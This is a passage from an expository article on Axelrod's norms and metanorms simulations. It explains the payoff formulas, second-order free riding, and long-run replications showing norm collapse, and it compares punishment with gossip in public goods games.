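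Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It cheats whenever S is lower than its boldness, and it punishes a cheater it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Each trait has one of eight values (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1), which the program assigns at random at the start.

A generation lasts four rounds. Agents whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The population stays at 20, though Axelrod didn't specify how. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, removed or copied agents at random to bring it back to 20. Scores reset to zero in each generation.

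Offspring inherit both traits, each stored as three binary digits. Each digit has a 1% chance of flipping, so on average slightly more than one of the population's 120 digits flips per generation. One flip can shift a trait by as much as 4/7, which is enough to turn an agent that never cheats into one that cheats at more than half of its opportunities.

If nobody cheats, everyone scores 0. If everyone cheats at every chance and nobody punishes, each agent gains 3 points and loses 19 every round, ending the generation with −64.

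### Lee's score

Axelrod illustrates the scoring with a player called Lee, who has a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7.

| Event | Points each time | Times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee cheats | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Another agent punishes Lee | −9 | 1 | −9 |
| Another agent cheats | −1 | 36 | −36 |
| Lee punishes a cheater | −2 | 9 | −18 |
| Score for the generation | | | −60 |

Only one of Lee's four chances to cheat had an S below 2/7, so Lee cheated once. One agent saw it and punished Lee, which turned a gain of 3 points into a net loss of 6. Lee also lost 36 points to other agents' cheating, which Lee could not prevent.

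Lee lost the remaining 18 points by punishing cheaters, and would have scored −42 without doing so. The nine punishments took 81 points from cheaters, but none made a cheater behave better, because agents keep their traits for life. Punishment works only through selection, by leaving bold agents with fewer offspring. Any benefit goes to the whole next generation, and Lee's descendants get no larger share than anyone else's.

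### When cheating pays

Selection in this game favours agents that outscore the others, even if their own scores are low. Boldness therefore spreads if it helps an agent outscore the rest.

Suppose that 19 agents never cheat and have an average vengefulness of V, and that a mutation gives the twentieth agent a boldness of b. In an average round:

1. The mutant cheats with probability b. It gains 3b points and each of the others loses b, which puts it 4b points ahead.
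2. When the mutant cheats, S lies somewhere between 0 and b and averages b/2. The probability that it cheats and a particular agent sees it is therefore b × b/2, or b²/2.
3. The 19 others punish what they see with probability V, at 9 points a time. This takes 19 × 9 × V × b²/2, or 171Vb²/2, from the mutant.
4. Each of the others spends 2 × V × b²/2 on punishing, which gives the mutant back a little of its lead.

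Altogether,

lead = 4b − 169Vb²/2

A cheater gains 3 points and takes 1 point from each rival, which puts it 4 points ahead of each of them. If all the others punished it, the cheater would lose 171 points and each punisher would lose 2, so the cheater would lose 169 points more than each of them.

The gain grows in proportion to b, but the loss grows with its square, because a bolder agent cheats more often and also takes chances at which more agents are likely to see it. The lead is greatest where its slope, 4 − 169Vb, is zero. The best boldness is therefore

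b = 4 / (169V)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1, which happens once V falls below about 0.024.

| Vengefulness of the others | Best boldness | Lead per round at the best boldness | Lead per round of an agent that always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −80.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −38.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.47 | −4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.95 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

By this formula, even when everyone punishes all the cheating they see, an agent does best by taking about one in 42 of its chances to cheat, those where S is close to zero. But the smallest boldness above zero in the simulation is 1/7, which beats never cheating only when vengefulness (V) is below 56/169, or about a third. Above that, agents in the simulation do best by not cheating at all.

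An agent trying only to maximize its own score, regardless of the others' scores, would choose 3/(171V), about a quarter lower. The difference arises because selection also favors agents that lower their rivals' scores. Galan and Izquierdo point out that a stable outcome of evolution therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player could raise its own payoff by acting differently.

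### Second-order free riding

Vengefulness is the only thing that holds cheating down, and selection wears it away. Imagine one agent that cheats at every chance, one that never cheats but punishes everything it sees, and 18 bystanders that neither cheat nor punish. The punisher sees the cheater half the time. In an average round:

- the cheater gains 3 points and loses 4.5 to punishment, for a score of −1.5
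- each bystander loses 1 point to the cheater, for a score of −1
- the punisher loses 1 point to the cheater and another to the act of punishing, for a score of −2

One determined punisher is enough to leave the cheater with a lower payoff than the bystanders, but the punisher ends up with the lowest payoff of all. The bystanders are second-order free riders, meaning that they obey the norm but let someone else give up payoff to enforce it.

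Punishers lose more when there is more cheating to punish. If everyone has a boldness of B, an agent that lowers its vengefulness from 1 to 0 saves 19B² points per round. Each of the other agents also saves 4.5B² because this agent no longer punishes them, so its relative gain over each of them is 14.5B². That gain comes to 14.5 points per generation when B is 1/2 but only 1.2 when B is 1/7, so vengefulness should decline more slowly once cheating is rare.

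A fully vengeful agent loses 2 points for each cheater it sees, while each cheater loses only the 9 points for its own offence. Among equally bold agents, a punisher would therefore gain on the others only in groups of five or fewer. In larger groups, punishing can still be an advantage when there are very few cheaters to punish. Galan and Izquierdo describe a population in which two agents always cheat and nobody else cheats or punishes. Either cheater would get the highest score by starting to punish the other.

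These pressures weaken the norm in stages. At the start, vengefulness averages about a half, so boldness lowers an agent's score and bold agents die out. Punishing the cheating that remains still lowers the punishers' scores, so vengefulness falls too. Eventually it is so low that a bold mutant outscores everyone, and its offspring take over the population.

The same problem exists in the public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pool. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) adds punishers that contribute like other cooperators and also fine every defector in their group. A punisher loses γ points per fine, which is less than the defector loses, so it ends up γ points behind an ordinary contributor for every defector present. As a possible solution, the paper lets the factor that multiplies contributions vary with the make-up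 of the group.

In Flentge and colleagues' simulation of sugar-gathering agents, respect for other agents' marked cells had nearly always died out. They then added a second inherited trait that made agents sanction those who ignored the marks. Only agents that respected marks would sanction, but an agent could respect marks without sanctioning, which left room for second-order free riders. Sanctions enforced the norm well when they cost the sanctioning agents nothing, but no longer reliably when they carried a cost.

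### Five short runs and a thousand long ones

Axelrod ran the norms game five times for 100 generations and got three kinds of outcome. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, and two ended with little of either. In the fifth, boldness was very low and enough vengefulness remained that Axelrod considered the norm partly established. He still concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

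In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) repeated the short experiment ten times and found the same three outcomes. The norm collapsed in two runs, one run kept high vengefulness and low boldness, and seven ended with low values of both.

In the most common result, hardly anyone cheats, but few agents would punish someone who did. By the formula above, an agent that always cheats outscores the others' average once their vengefulness is below 8/169, or about 0.05. In one of the runs that Mahmoud and colleagues followed in detail, boldness and vengefulness had both fallen to low levels when a mutation produced a much bolder agent at around the 60th generation. Average boldness then rose steeply to 1 and stayed there.

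With 100 generations, then, the outcome depends largely on whether such a mutant has appeared yet. Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They counted a norm as collapsed when average boldness was at least 6/7 and average vengefulness at most 1/7, and as established when boldness was at most 2/7 and vengefulness at least 5/7. In the long run, the norm almost always collapsed, so Axelrod's conclusion was right, although his own runs gave it little support.

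Mahmoud and colleagues also ran the simulation for a million generations, and the norm collapsed in all ten runs. It also collapsed in Galan and Izquierdo's program, which differed only in how it handled reproduction when all agents had the same score. The standard deviation is then zero, so every agent counts as one standard deviation above the average, and Axelrod's rule would give each of them two offspring. Galan and Izquierdo applied the rule and then removed half of the offspring at random, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues gave each agent one offspring.

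Galan and Izquierdo argue that models like this one have no fixed number of steps that corresponds to the short or the long term in a real society, so the million-generation runs may be relevant even though few human institutions last that long. The length of the runs also matters less here because some norms had already collapsed within 100 generations.

The starting population makes no difference in the long run. With 64 possible combinations of traits and 20 agents, the game has 64²⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁶. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that mutation can turn any of these states into any other in a single step. The program therefore eventually spends a fixed share of its time in each state, whatever state it began in. Even a collapsed norm will occasionally recover, though these recoveries take up very little of the time.

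Without mutation, a population whose agents are all alike can never change, and the starting values matter a great deal. Mahmoud and colleagues switched mutation off in 40 runs of a million generations each, and none collapsed. A population with low boldness and low vengefulness stayed that way because no bold agent ever appeared to take advantage of it.

### Why collapse is the only stable state

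Galan and Izquierdo also proved that selection has only one resting place in this game. They call a state evolutionarily stable if it meets three conditions:

- All agents have the same expected score, so selection favours none of them.
- If any single agent changes its traits, it scores strictly less than every other agent.
- After such a change, the other agents still score the same as one another.

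The proof lets boldness and vengefulness take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only eight. It can be put in four steps.

1. All agents must have the same traits. If two of them differed in vengefulness, a third agent that became bolder would cause one of them to spend more on punishing than the other, and their scores would no longer match. If two differed in boldness, a third agent that became more vengeful would punish one of them more than the other.
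2. If the shared boldness is above zero, vengefulness must be zero. Otherwise, an agent could get ahead of the rest by punishing less.
3. If vengefulness is zero, boldness must be 1, since each extra bit of cheating then puts an agent further ahead.
4. Boldness can't be zero either. For a very small b, the lead 4b − 169Vb²/2 is positive at any level of vengefulness, so an agent that cheated very rarely would outscore the others.

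The only remaining state, in which everyone always cheats and nobody punishes, meets all three conditions. An agent that cheated less would fall behind the others by up to 4 points per round. An agent that began to punish everything it saw would face 19 constant cheaters and fall 58 points behind them in a generation. This is why a few vengeful mutants can't revive the norm, even though everyone in the collapsed population scores −64 and could score 0.

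Step 4 doesn't carry over exactly to the simulation, where no agent can have a boldness between 0 and 1/7. If nobody cheats and vengefulness is above a third, no available level of boldness scores higher than a boldness of zero. But the norm still isn't stable by the definition above. When there is nothing to punish, an agent that loses its vengefulness scores the same as everyone else, so selection doesn't remove it. Vengefulness can then drift up or down by chance until it is low enough for cheating to raise an agent's score. The norm is also in danger when there is cheating, because agents lose points by punishing.

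### Sanctions that earn richer food

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, which requires agents to punish those who fail to punish. Saam and Harrer added sanctions to the food grid, and their version rewarded agents that punished.

Their experiment follows the sociologist Haferkamp, who theorized that well-off groups get norms that suit them by giving some of their resources to poorer groups. Each agent had an even chance of being a follower or a norm-breaker, and the norm-breakers were either all blind or all strategic. Followers began with 40 points of strength and 20 units of "power", and norm-breakers began with 20 and 10. In every round, each follower contributed 1 point to a fund that all agents shared equally.

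Each sanction took 4 points from the follower and 6 from the attacker, and gave the follower one unit of power. Food that appeared for an agent was worth 20 points plus that agent's power, so followers got a private return from punishing, which Axelrod's agents never did.

| Population | Group | Average strength | Spread within the group | Attacks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agents and followers | Blind | 3,437 | 3,038 | 7,775 | 10 |
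| | Followers | 3,717 | 759 | 2,757 | 209 |
| Strategic agents and followers | Strategic | 6,195 | 1,149 | 3,793 | 10 |
| | Followers | 2,086 | 584 | 3,858 | 118 |

With sanctions, followers finished 280 points ahead of blind agents, whereas they had trailed by 1,097 in the original program, which had no sanctions. Results varied so much between matches that followers probably won only about six in ten. Followers lost to strategic agents by 4,109 points.

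The fund accounts for much of that defeat. Over 2,000 rounds, a follower contributed 2,000 points and got about 1,000 back, while each norm-breaker received about 1,000 without contributing. This shifted the difference between the two groups by about 2,000 points in the norm-breakers' favor. Simply subtracting that shift would put followers roughly 2,300 points ahead of blind agents and roughly 2,100 behind strategic agents. A run without the fund might have turned out differently, because strength also decides fights, but sanctions and richer food don't seem to have been enough for followers to catch up with the strategic agents.

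The sanctions did little to narrow the gap. Power rises by one unit per sanction, so the figures imply that each follower imposed about 98 sanctions on strategic agents and 189 on blind ones. Each sanction brought the follower and the offender only 2 points closer, or about 200 points over a match against strategic agents. A punished agent lost one and a half times as much as the punisher, compared with four and a half times in Axelrod's game.

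Only the richer food could really help, and strategic agents could steal it. Saam and Harrer explain that these agents attacked less often because they stole larger and larger items from followers and spent a long time eating them. Followers attacked more often to recover what they had lost. They made slightly more attacks than the strategic agents, so the norm no longer kept them the more peaceful group. The long meals also delayed new food for everyone else.

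Saam and Harrer describe their treatment of power as incomplete, because followers gain it without limit and never use it up. The experiment also can't show whether agents would choose to punish for this reward. Every follower was programmed to sanction whenever it could, and no strategy could spread or die out, so second-order free riding was impossible.

### Where punishers can keep up

In the norms game, punished agents never change their behaviour, and any later improvement benefits everyone equally. Punishers need not face either disadvantage in other settings.

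In the simulations of *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, the threat of punishment could induce agents to cooperate. Some agents became second-order free riders, who cooperated but never punished, but punishers gained more from their own punishments than these free riders did. Moderate punishment was enough, as populations whose agents were inclined to punish about 10% to 40% of defections cooperated 65% to 95% of the time in the last round of a generation. The inclination to punish was much weaker where agents interacted only briefly and cooperation brought little benefit. Brief interactions would also leave a punisher little time to profit from a reformed partner.

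Location can also help punishers. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* places players of a public goods game on a lattice, where they interact only with their neighbors. Some cooperate and punish defectors ("moralists"), some cooperate without punishing, some defect without punishing, and some defect but punish other defectors ("immoralists"). The four types start out evenly mixed.

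Defectors prevailed early on, but after 100 steps the majority were ordinary cooperators, which didn't punish and earned high payoffs in clusters of their own kind. The immoralists had almost disappeared. Moralists formed separate clusters, with defectors in between. From then on, the two kinds of cooperator mostly competed with defectors instead of each other. Defectors eliminated the ordinary cooperators but were largely replaced by moralists, who ended as a large majority with a few defectors among them.

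Punishers did not have to outscore second-order free riders directly, because defectors eliminated the free riders. In Axelrod's model, by contrast, all twenty agents affect one another, so a punisher protects every bystander as well as itself.

Heavier fines do not always help the punishers on the lattice. When a fine is large compared with its cost, the defectors die out before they have eliminated the cooperators that don't punish. The contest between those cooperators and the moralists then takes an extremely long time, because the moralists have no one left to punish.

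*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists other theoretical models in which costly punishment survives because of competition between groups, reputation, the freedom to stay out of the game, networks, or commitments that players make in advance. Each of these can also support cooperation without punishment. Costly punishment thus seems to need conditions that already favour cooperation, and Axelrod's norms game has none of them.

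## Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's remedy for second-order free riding was the metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see cheating and do not punish it. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, quote the sociologist James Coleman's example of London's financial district, where investment bankers refuse to deal with anyone who has broken the code of ethics or with anyone who still deals with the offender. Coleman thought such a system would be hard to maintain unless the community was very close and its members had very similar interests.

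### One extra step in the norms game

Axelrod's metanorms game keeps the agents, payoffs and inheritance of the norms game, and each act of cheating still has its own S, the probability that any other agent sees it. The game adds a step when a witness does not punish the cheater. Each of the remaining 18 agents notices this with the same probability S and, if it notices, punishes the witness with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. This takes 9 points from the witness and 2 from the punisher, the same as when an agent punishes a cheater.

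An agent that overlooks a lenient witness risks nothing, because the game has no further step.

Suppose S is 0.5 and all the other agents are fully vengeful. A witness loses 2 points by punishing the cheater. If it does not punish the cheater, about nine agents notice and punish it, and it loses about 81 points.

The penalties can be much larger than this. An agent gains at most 3 points per round by cheating, but it loses 171 if all 19 others punish it. If the others all cheat too and it punishes none of them, it can lose 19 × 18 × 9 = 3,078 points for leniency in a single round.

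One trait, vengefulness, governs how readily an agent punishes both cheaters and lenient witnesses. Axelrod considered this link essential. Without it, an agent could keep punishing cheaters but avoid losing points by punishing lenient witnesses. Once enough agents did this, agents could also let cheaters off safely, and the norm would collapse.

With this link, the norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs of 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

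### Results over longer runs

Galan and Izquierdo reproduced the result of Axelrod's five runs, finding the norm in place after 100 generations in almost every run. But when they continued the same runs to a million generations, the norm usually collapsed. The table compares these results with those from variants that they and Mahmoud and colleagues tried.

| Version of the metanorms game | Runs | Generations | Outcome |
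|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | 5 | 100 | Norm held in all runs |
| Galan and Izquierdo, Axelrod's values | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Collapse in nearly 70% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, one offspring each in a tie | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Collapse in 13% |
| Galan and Izquierdo, a tenth of the mutation rate | 1,000 | 200,000 | Much faster and more lasting collapse |
| Galan and Izquierdo, a tenth of the points for punishing leniency | 1,000 | 200,000 | Fast and lasting collapse |
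| Galan and Izquierdo, selection by random tournament | 1,000 | 200,000 | Fast collapse, nearly always |
| Galan and Izquierdo, 10 points for cheating instead of 3 | 1,000 | 200,000 | Norm held in almost all runs |

The difference between 70% and 13% comes from how the two teams treated ties, which hardly mattered in the norms game. When nobody cheats, all agents tie at zero. Galan and Izquierdo then removed offspring at random, which left some agents with two and others with none. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a population in which this random removal cut average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation, although all agents had the same score. If each agent has one offspring instead, a tie leaves vengefulness unchanged apart from mutation.

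Galan and Izquierdo also replaced Axelrod's rule for choosing parents with three others that likewise favour high scorers:

- In a random tournament, the program draws two agents, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times.
- In roulette-wheel selection, an agent's chance of being the next parent is proportional to its lead over the lowest scorer.
- In average selection, agents at or above the average leave two offspring and the rest leave none.

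The norm collapsed more easily under all three rules. Each involves more chance than Axelrod's rule, so vengefulness can drift further before the next act of cheating tests it. The idea of a metanorm gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over the others, so it is hard to treat Axelrod's result as a general finding about metanorms.

A lower mutation rate speeds up collapse for a similar reason. Mutation keeps producing slightly bold agents, and their cheating gives vengeful agents a chance to penalise lenient ones. When these mutants appear less often, vengefulness has more time to drift. Galan and Izquierdo's populations took about 300,000 generations to settle into collapse at Axelrod's mutation rate of 1% per digit, and about 25,000 at 0.1%.

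Mahmoud and colleagues found that this pattern reverses at still lower rates. In sets of ten runs, collapse was most common at a rate of around 0.5%, where 80% of runs collapsed. At 0.1%, 20 of 50 runs of 400,000 generations collapsed. At 0.01%, none did. They leave the exact relationship open. Collapse may be absent at the lowest rate because it needs several unlikely changes to coincide, and only about 4,800 digits flip in the whole run.

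### How leniency escapes notice

Galan and Izquierdo attribute the weakness of the metanorm to its success in reducing boldness. When boldness is very low, agents cheat only when S, the chance that any given agent sees them, is very low. S is also the chance that any given agent notices a witness who fails to punish. If S is 0.01 and everyone else is fully vengeful, a witness loses 2 points by punishing but only 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62 points on average by letting the cheater off.

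The formula from the norms game can be extended to show where leniency starts to pay. Suppose that all agents have boldness B, and that one agent stops punishing while the others remain fully vengeful. In an average round:

1. Without metanorms, the lenient agent would gain 14.5B² points on each of the others, as in the norms game.
2. It now loses points whenever it sees a cheater and another agent notices its leniency. Both events have probability S, so their joint probability is S², which adds up to B³/3 over the chances that an agent takes. With 19 possible cheaters, 18 possible punishers and 9 points each time, the total loss is 1,026B³.
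3. Each of the others spends 12B³ on punishing the lenient agent, which gives it back a little of the difference.

Altogether,

lead from leniency = 14.5B² − 1,014B³

This is positive when B is below about 0.014. If the others' average vengefulness is V instead of 1, the number 1,014 becomes 1,188V − 174, and the threshold rises as V falls.

| Vengefulness of the others | Leniency pays if boldness is below | Best boldness for a cheater |
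|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

In the upper two rows, a population at the best level of boldness cheats just often enough to make punishing worthwhile. In the last row, it doesn't cheat often enough, so vengefulness falls further and boldness rises. Once vengefulness (V) is below about 0.16, agents do better by being lenient at any level of boldness.

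Galan and Izquierdo proved that, if traits can take any value, the metanorms game has exactly two evolutionarily stable states. In one, all agents are fully vengeful and have a boldness of 4/169, or about 0.024. In the other, everyone always cheats and nobody punishes. The norms game has only the second state, so the metanorm creates a state in which selection maintains the norm. However, the boldness in that state, 0.024, is uncomfortably close to 0.014.

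That state also depends on agents competing with one another. An agent interested only in its own score would choose a boldness of 3/171 (0.0175), but punishing would raise its score only if the others' boldness was above 1/54 (0.0185). A population of such agents would cheat slightly too little to make punishing worthwhile.

In the simulation itself, boldness can't settle at 0.024 because its lowest value above zero is 1/7. Once a norm is established, usually nobody cheats, so vengefulness can drift until a bold mutant takes over, as in the norms game.

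Metanorms also make a collapsed norm harder for a lone punisher to revive. When everyone always cheats and nobody punishes, a fully vengeful mutant has to punish the others both for cheating and for letting cheaters off. By the same formula, it falls 188.5 points per round behind the others, compared with 14.5 in the norms game. But several such mutants at once can succeed. If about three of the other 19 agents are fully vengeful, leniency becomes so risky that vengefulness becomes advantageous. This probably explains why Galan and Izquierdo's populations sometimes recovered at the higher mutation rate.

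### Milder penalties and stronger temptation

Galan and Izquierdo thought it unrealistic to treat letting a cheater off as seriously as cheating. They cite Yamagishi and Takahashi's example of a meeting, where people may grumble at a latecomer but would seldom grumble at colleagues for not complaining. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for leniency and the cost of imposing it to a tenth (0.9 and 0.2 points), the stable state with the norm in place disappeared. In the formula above, this change raises the threshold for fully vengeful neighbours from 0.014 to 0.14, far above the 0.024 at which cheating is most profitable.

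A stronger temptation had the opposite effect. When successful cheating earned 10 points instead of 3, the norm held in almost all runs. The best boldness among fully vengeful agents rises from 4/169 to 11/169, or 0.065. This is more than four times the level at which leniency would be advantageous. Agents cheat more often and less secretly, so they expose lenient witnesses, and selection keeps vengefulness high. Galan and Izquierdo report that a lower penalty for cheating has much the same effect.

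The effect should be even stronger in the simulation because of its coarse steps. With a temptation of 3, a boldness of 1/7 does better than never cheating only after the others' vengefulness has fallen to about a third, when little enforcement is left. With a temptation of 10, it does better as soon as their vengefulness drops below about nine tenths, so the norm is first tested while nearly everyone is still willing to enforce it.

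Galan and Izquierdo stress that the result needs a strong link between the two kinds of punishment. Higher temptation helps only because the agents that punish cheaters also punish leniency, so it would be rash to conclude that societies should make cheating more attractive.

### Separating the two kinds of punishment

Prietula and Conway tested Axelrod's belief in the link between punishing cheaters and punishing lenient witnesses by giving agents a third trait, which governed only the latter. They ran the model with and without the link, 100 times each for 1,000 generations. The norm held in both versions, which did not differ significantly in boldness, vengefulness or the amount of cheating. The new trait settled about 40% below vengefulness. They conclude that the link is unnecessary and that separate traits let agents enforce the norm with less effort.

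The test was too short to settle the question, because even linked norms usually survive for 1,000 generations and collapse much later. Galan and Izquierdo expect an unlinked norm to fail eventually, because agents that obey it without enforcing it would outscore the enforcers.

Efficiency may explain the lower value of the third trait, but so may random mutation. When every witness punishes, a readiness to punish lenient witnesses doesn't affect anyone's score, so mutation would move the trait towards an average of one half. If vengefulness was between 0.8 and 0.9, a value 40% lower would be close to one half.

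Prietula and Conway's settings also list the probability of noticing a lenient witness as a random number of its own. If their program drew it separately from S, agents would notice leniency half the time on average, however well hidden the original cheating was. That would close the escape route in both versions of their game and make the norm look more stable than it is under Axelrod's rules.

### Agents that learn from their own scores

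In Axelrod's model, agents never change during their lives, and they can punish a witness for letting cheating pass even if they didn't see the cheating. *Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model*, by Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues, allows only agents that saw the cheating to punish the witness. Its agents also learn instead of dying and leaving offspring, so they don't need to know anyone else's traits.

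Each agent keeps separate accounts of what it gained or lost by cheating, what it spent on punishing, and what it lost through leniency. At the end of a round, an agent that scored below average usually adjusts its traits as follows:

- It lowers its boldness by 1/7 if cheating lost it points, and otherwise raises it by 1/7.
- It lowers its vengefulness by 1/7 if it lost more by punishing than through leniency, and otherwise raises it by 1/7.

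With a probability of 1%, it picks new traits at random instead. The norm held in all 1,000 runs of a million steps each.

With Axelrod's values, the evolutionary version collapsed in 13% or nearly 70% of runs of the same length, depending on how ties were treated. The learning agents did better even though they have fewer opportunities to punish leniency. The learning rule partly explains this. Agents that score at or above the average never change, so if nobody cheats and all scores are equal, vengefulness stays where it is, and the drift that weakens Axelrod's norm cannot occur. The rule also settles ties in favour of the norm, so an agent that has neither punished anyone nor been punished for leniency still raises its vengefulness if its score is below average, although it has no evidence that punishing would help.

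### A norm without metanorms

In a network model from 2015, a norm can hold even though nobody punishes leniency. A thousand agents play the norms game, and each can see only its neighbours. In two of the three network types, agents have about 100 neighbours. Every four rounds, agents that are not doing especially well copy the traits of a neighbour that is. After 5,000 steps, agents in these two network types had low boldness, cheated little and were moderately vengeful in many settings.

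To decide whether to cheat, the agents compare their boldness with the estimated chance that at least one neighbour will see them, whereas Axelrod's agents use the chance that a given agent will. If each of 100 neighbours has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 63%, so only very bold agents cheat. At 10% per neighbour, someone is virtually certain to notice, and agents cheat only when they misjudge the risk. Agents with many neighbours are therefore cautious even if none of those neighbours would punish them.

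Vengefulness did not always rise with the chance of noticing cheating. When that chance was 10% or 20%, many neighbours saw the occasional misguided cheater, and those willing to punish lost points, so vengefulness fell. At 1% or less, agents seldom had to punish anyone, so selection put little pressure on vengefulness and it stayed fairly high.

The result also depends on the scoring. Agents carry their points over from one period to the next, so neighbours can keep copying an agent that did well early on long after its traits have stopped being useful. When the scores returned to zero every four rounds, as in Axelrod's game, the norm collapsed again in the less watchful populations. The network model therefore doesn't show that limited sight alone can replace metanorms.

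### When the strong enforce a norm on the weak

Prietula and Conway also re-examined a version of the game in which Axelrod divided the agents into a strong group of 20 and a weak group of 10. Cheating hurts only the other group, and only the other group's members punish it. A strong agent takes 9 points from a weak cheater, but a weak agent takes only 3 from a strong one. Agents punish leniency only within their own group.

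Without metanorms, both groups cheated freely. With metanorms and linked traits, boldness fell but stayed above the midpoint of its scale in both groups, so Prietula and Conway did not count the norm as established. The strong group cheated more than the weak group.

When the researchers separated the two kinds of punishment, the weak group's average boldness fell to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 7, while the strong group's remained high. Strong agents continued to cheat but established a norm against cheating by weak agents, whom they punished for it. They needed only a little punishment within their own group to keep this up.

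### Cooperation or anything else

A metanorm rewards agents for enforcing a rule, whatever the rule requires. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), a mathematical study. They found that punishment can support cooperation.

In one account, an individual punisher gains enough from the cooperation it enforces to make up for what it loses by punishing. According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of the result, such punishers can spread at first, but second-order free riding keeps them to a modest share of the population.

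The other way relies on what Boyd and Richerson call moralistic strategies. Moralists cooperate, and they punish both those who don't cooperate and those who fail to punish. If the penalties are large enough, a population of moralists is stable because cheating and failing to punish both lower an individual's payoff.

The argument works equally well for a useless rule. Take 20 agents with Axelrod's penalties, and suppose the rule is that everyone must throw away 10 points per round. Everyone sees what everyone else does, and all 20 are moralists:

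- An agent that obeys loses 10 points.
- An agent that refuses keeps its 10 points but loses 9 to each of the other 19, or 171 in total.
- An agent that obeys but lets a refuser off saves 2 points and loses 9 to each of the remaining 18, or 162 in total.

The rule is therefore stable, although all 20 agents would be 10 points per round better off without it. More generally, if obeying costs an agent c points, each punishment takes p points and the group has n members, nobody gains by refusing as long as

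c < p × (n − 1)

This condition does not depend on the benefit to the group, which could be large, zero or negative, so the same punishment could sustain a harmful rule. While everyone obeys, the moralists have nobody to punish, so they give up nothing to maintain the rule beyond what obeying it requires.

Stability doesn't explain how a rule gets started. A single moralist among 19 refusers would lose 38 points per round by punishing their refusals, and more by punishing their leniency, while each refuser would lose 9 points from the moralist's punishment. Useful and useless rules face the same obstacle, and which rule a population ends up with may depend largely on its history. Prietula and Conway cite the argument that only competition between groups can favour rules that help the group, because groups with wasteful rules would lose to others.

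Sripada, in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, contrasts explanations of moral compliance that rely on punishment with those that rely on reciprocity. Reciprocity can support a narrower range of behaviour, because people have a reason to keep returning favours only if the favours are worth having, whereas people who obey to avoid a penalty don't need to receive anything worthwhile in return.

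Critics doubt that metanorms solve the original problem. Henrich and Boyd object that metanorms move it up a level, because someone must also punish those who overlook lenient witnesses. Prietula and Conway list other objections, including Elster's that researchers have seldom documented metanorms in practice and Lichbach's that metanorms can work only in small, close-knit communities. Boyd and Richerson's moralists avoid the regress by applying one rule at every level, and Axelrod's agents avoid it because a single trait governs how they punish both cheaters and lenient witnesses. In both cases, the modeller builds in the consistency between levels. If agents could punish cheaters but go easy on lenient witnesses and ignore everything beyond that, this consistency would have to emerge during the simulation.

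## Punishment and gossip compared and combined

Reputation gives agents two alternatives to metanorms. They can avoid known cheaters instead of punishing them, or they can treat punishers better than non-punishers. In *Punishment and Gossip* (2014), Giardini, Paolucci and colleagues compare punishers and gossipers by putting them in the same public goods game.

### Seven types of agent

Each agent starts with 50 points. At every step, the program sorts the agents at random into groups of 5, 10, 25 or 50, and each agent either puts 1 point into its group's pool or keeps it. The program triples the pool and divides it equally. An agent that runs out of points dies and is not replaced. A run lasts 100 steps, and the researchers ran each setting 20 times.

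Cooperators always contribute and free-riders never do. The other five types contribute at first and react only when free-riders make up more than 20% of their group.

| Type | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Stops contributing |
| Nice punisher | Fines free-riders and keeps contributing |
| Mean punisher | Fines free-riders and stops contributing |
| Nice gossiper | Spreads free-riders' names and keeps contributing |
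| Mean gossiper | Spreads free-riders' names and stops contributing |

A fine takes 2 or 5 points from the free-rider and 0.2 or 1 from the punisher, depending on the experiment. Punishers act once everyone's contribution is known, so they need no memory, but by then the free-rider has already received its share.

Gossipers can act earlier. Each remembers who failed to contribute in its own groups and adds the names it hears from other gossipers, who pass on 0, 1 or 10 reports per step. It then checks its new group against this list. If the group contains too many known free-riders, the gossiper either withholds its contribution but still takes a share of the pool, or sits out the step and gets nothing, which it can't do twice in a row. The researchers tested these two responses separately.

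### Cooperation with one remedy and with both

| Remedy | Setting | Share of agents contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fine of 5 | 100% in every group size |
| Punishment | Fine of 2, punisher pays 1 | Lowest of the four punishment settings |
| Gossip | Gossipers sit out | About 70% on average |
| Gossip | Gossipers withhold | Falls over time, faster with more gossip |
| Both | Gossipers sit out | 100% in large groups, except with a fine of 2 that costs 1 |
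| Both | Gossipers withhold | Usually lower, especially with 10 reports per step |

Free-riders never contribute, so a contribution rate of 100% means that they have all died. Only fines can kill them, because they put nothing into the pool and can't lose points in any other way. The punishment runs began with five types in equal numbers. If the gossip runs did too, free-riders made up a fifth of the agents, so contributions could hardly rise above 80%, and an average of 70% is close to that limit.

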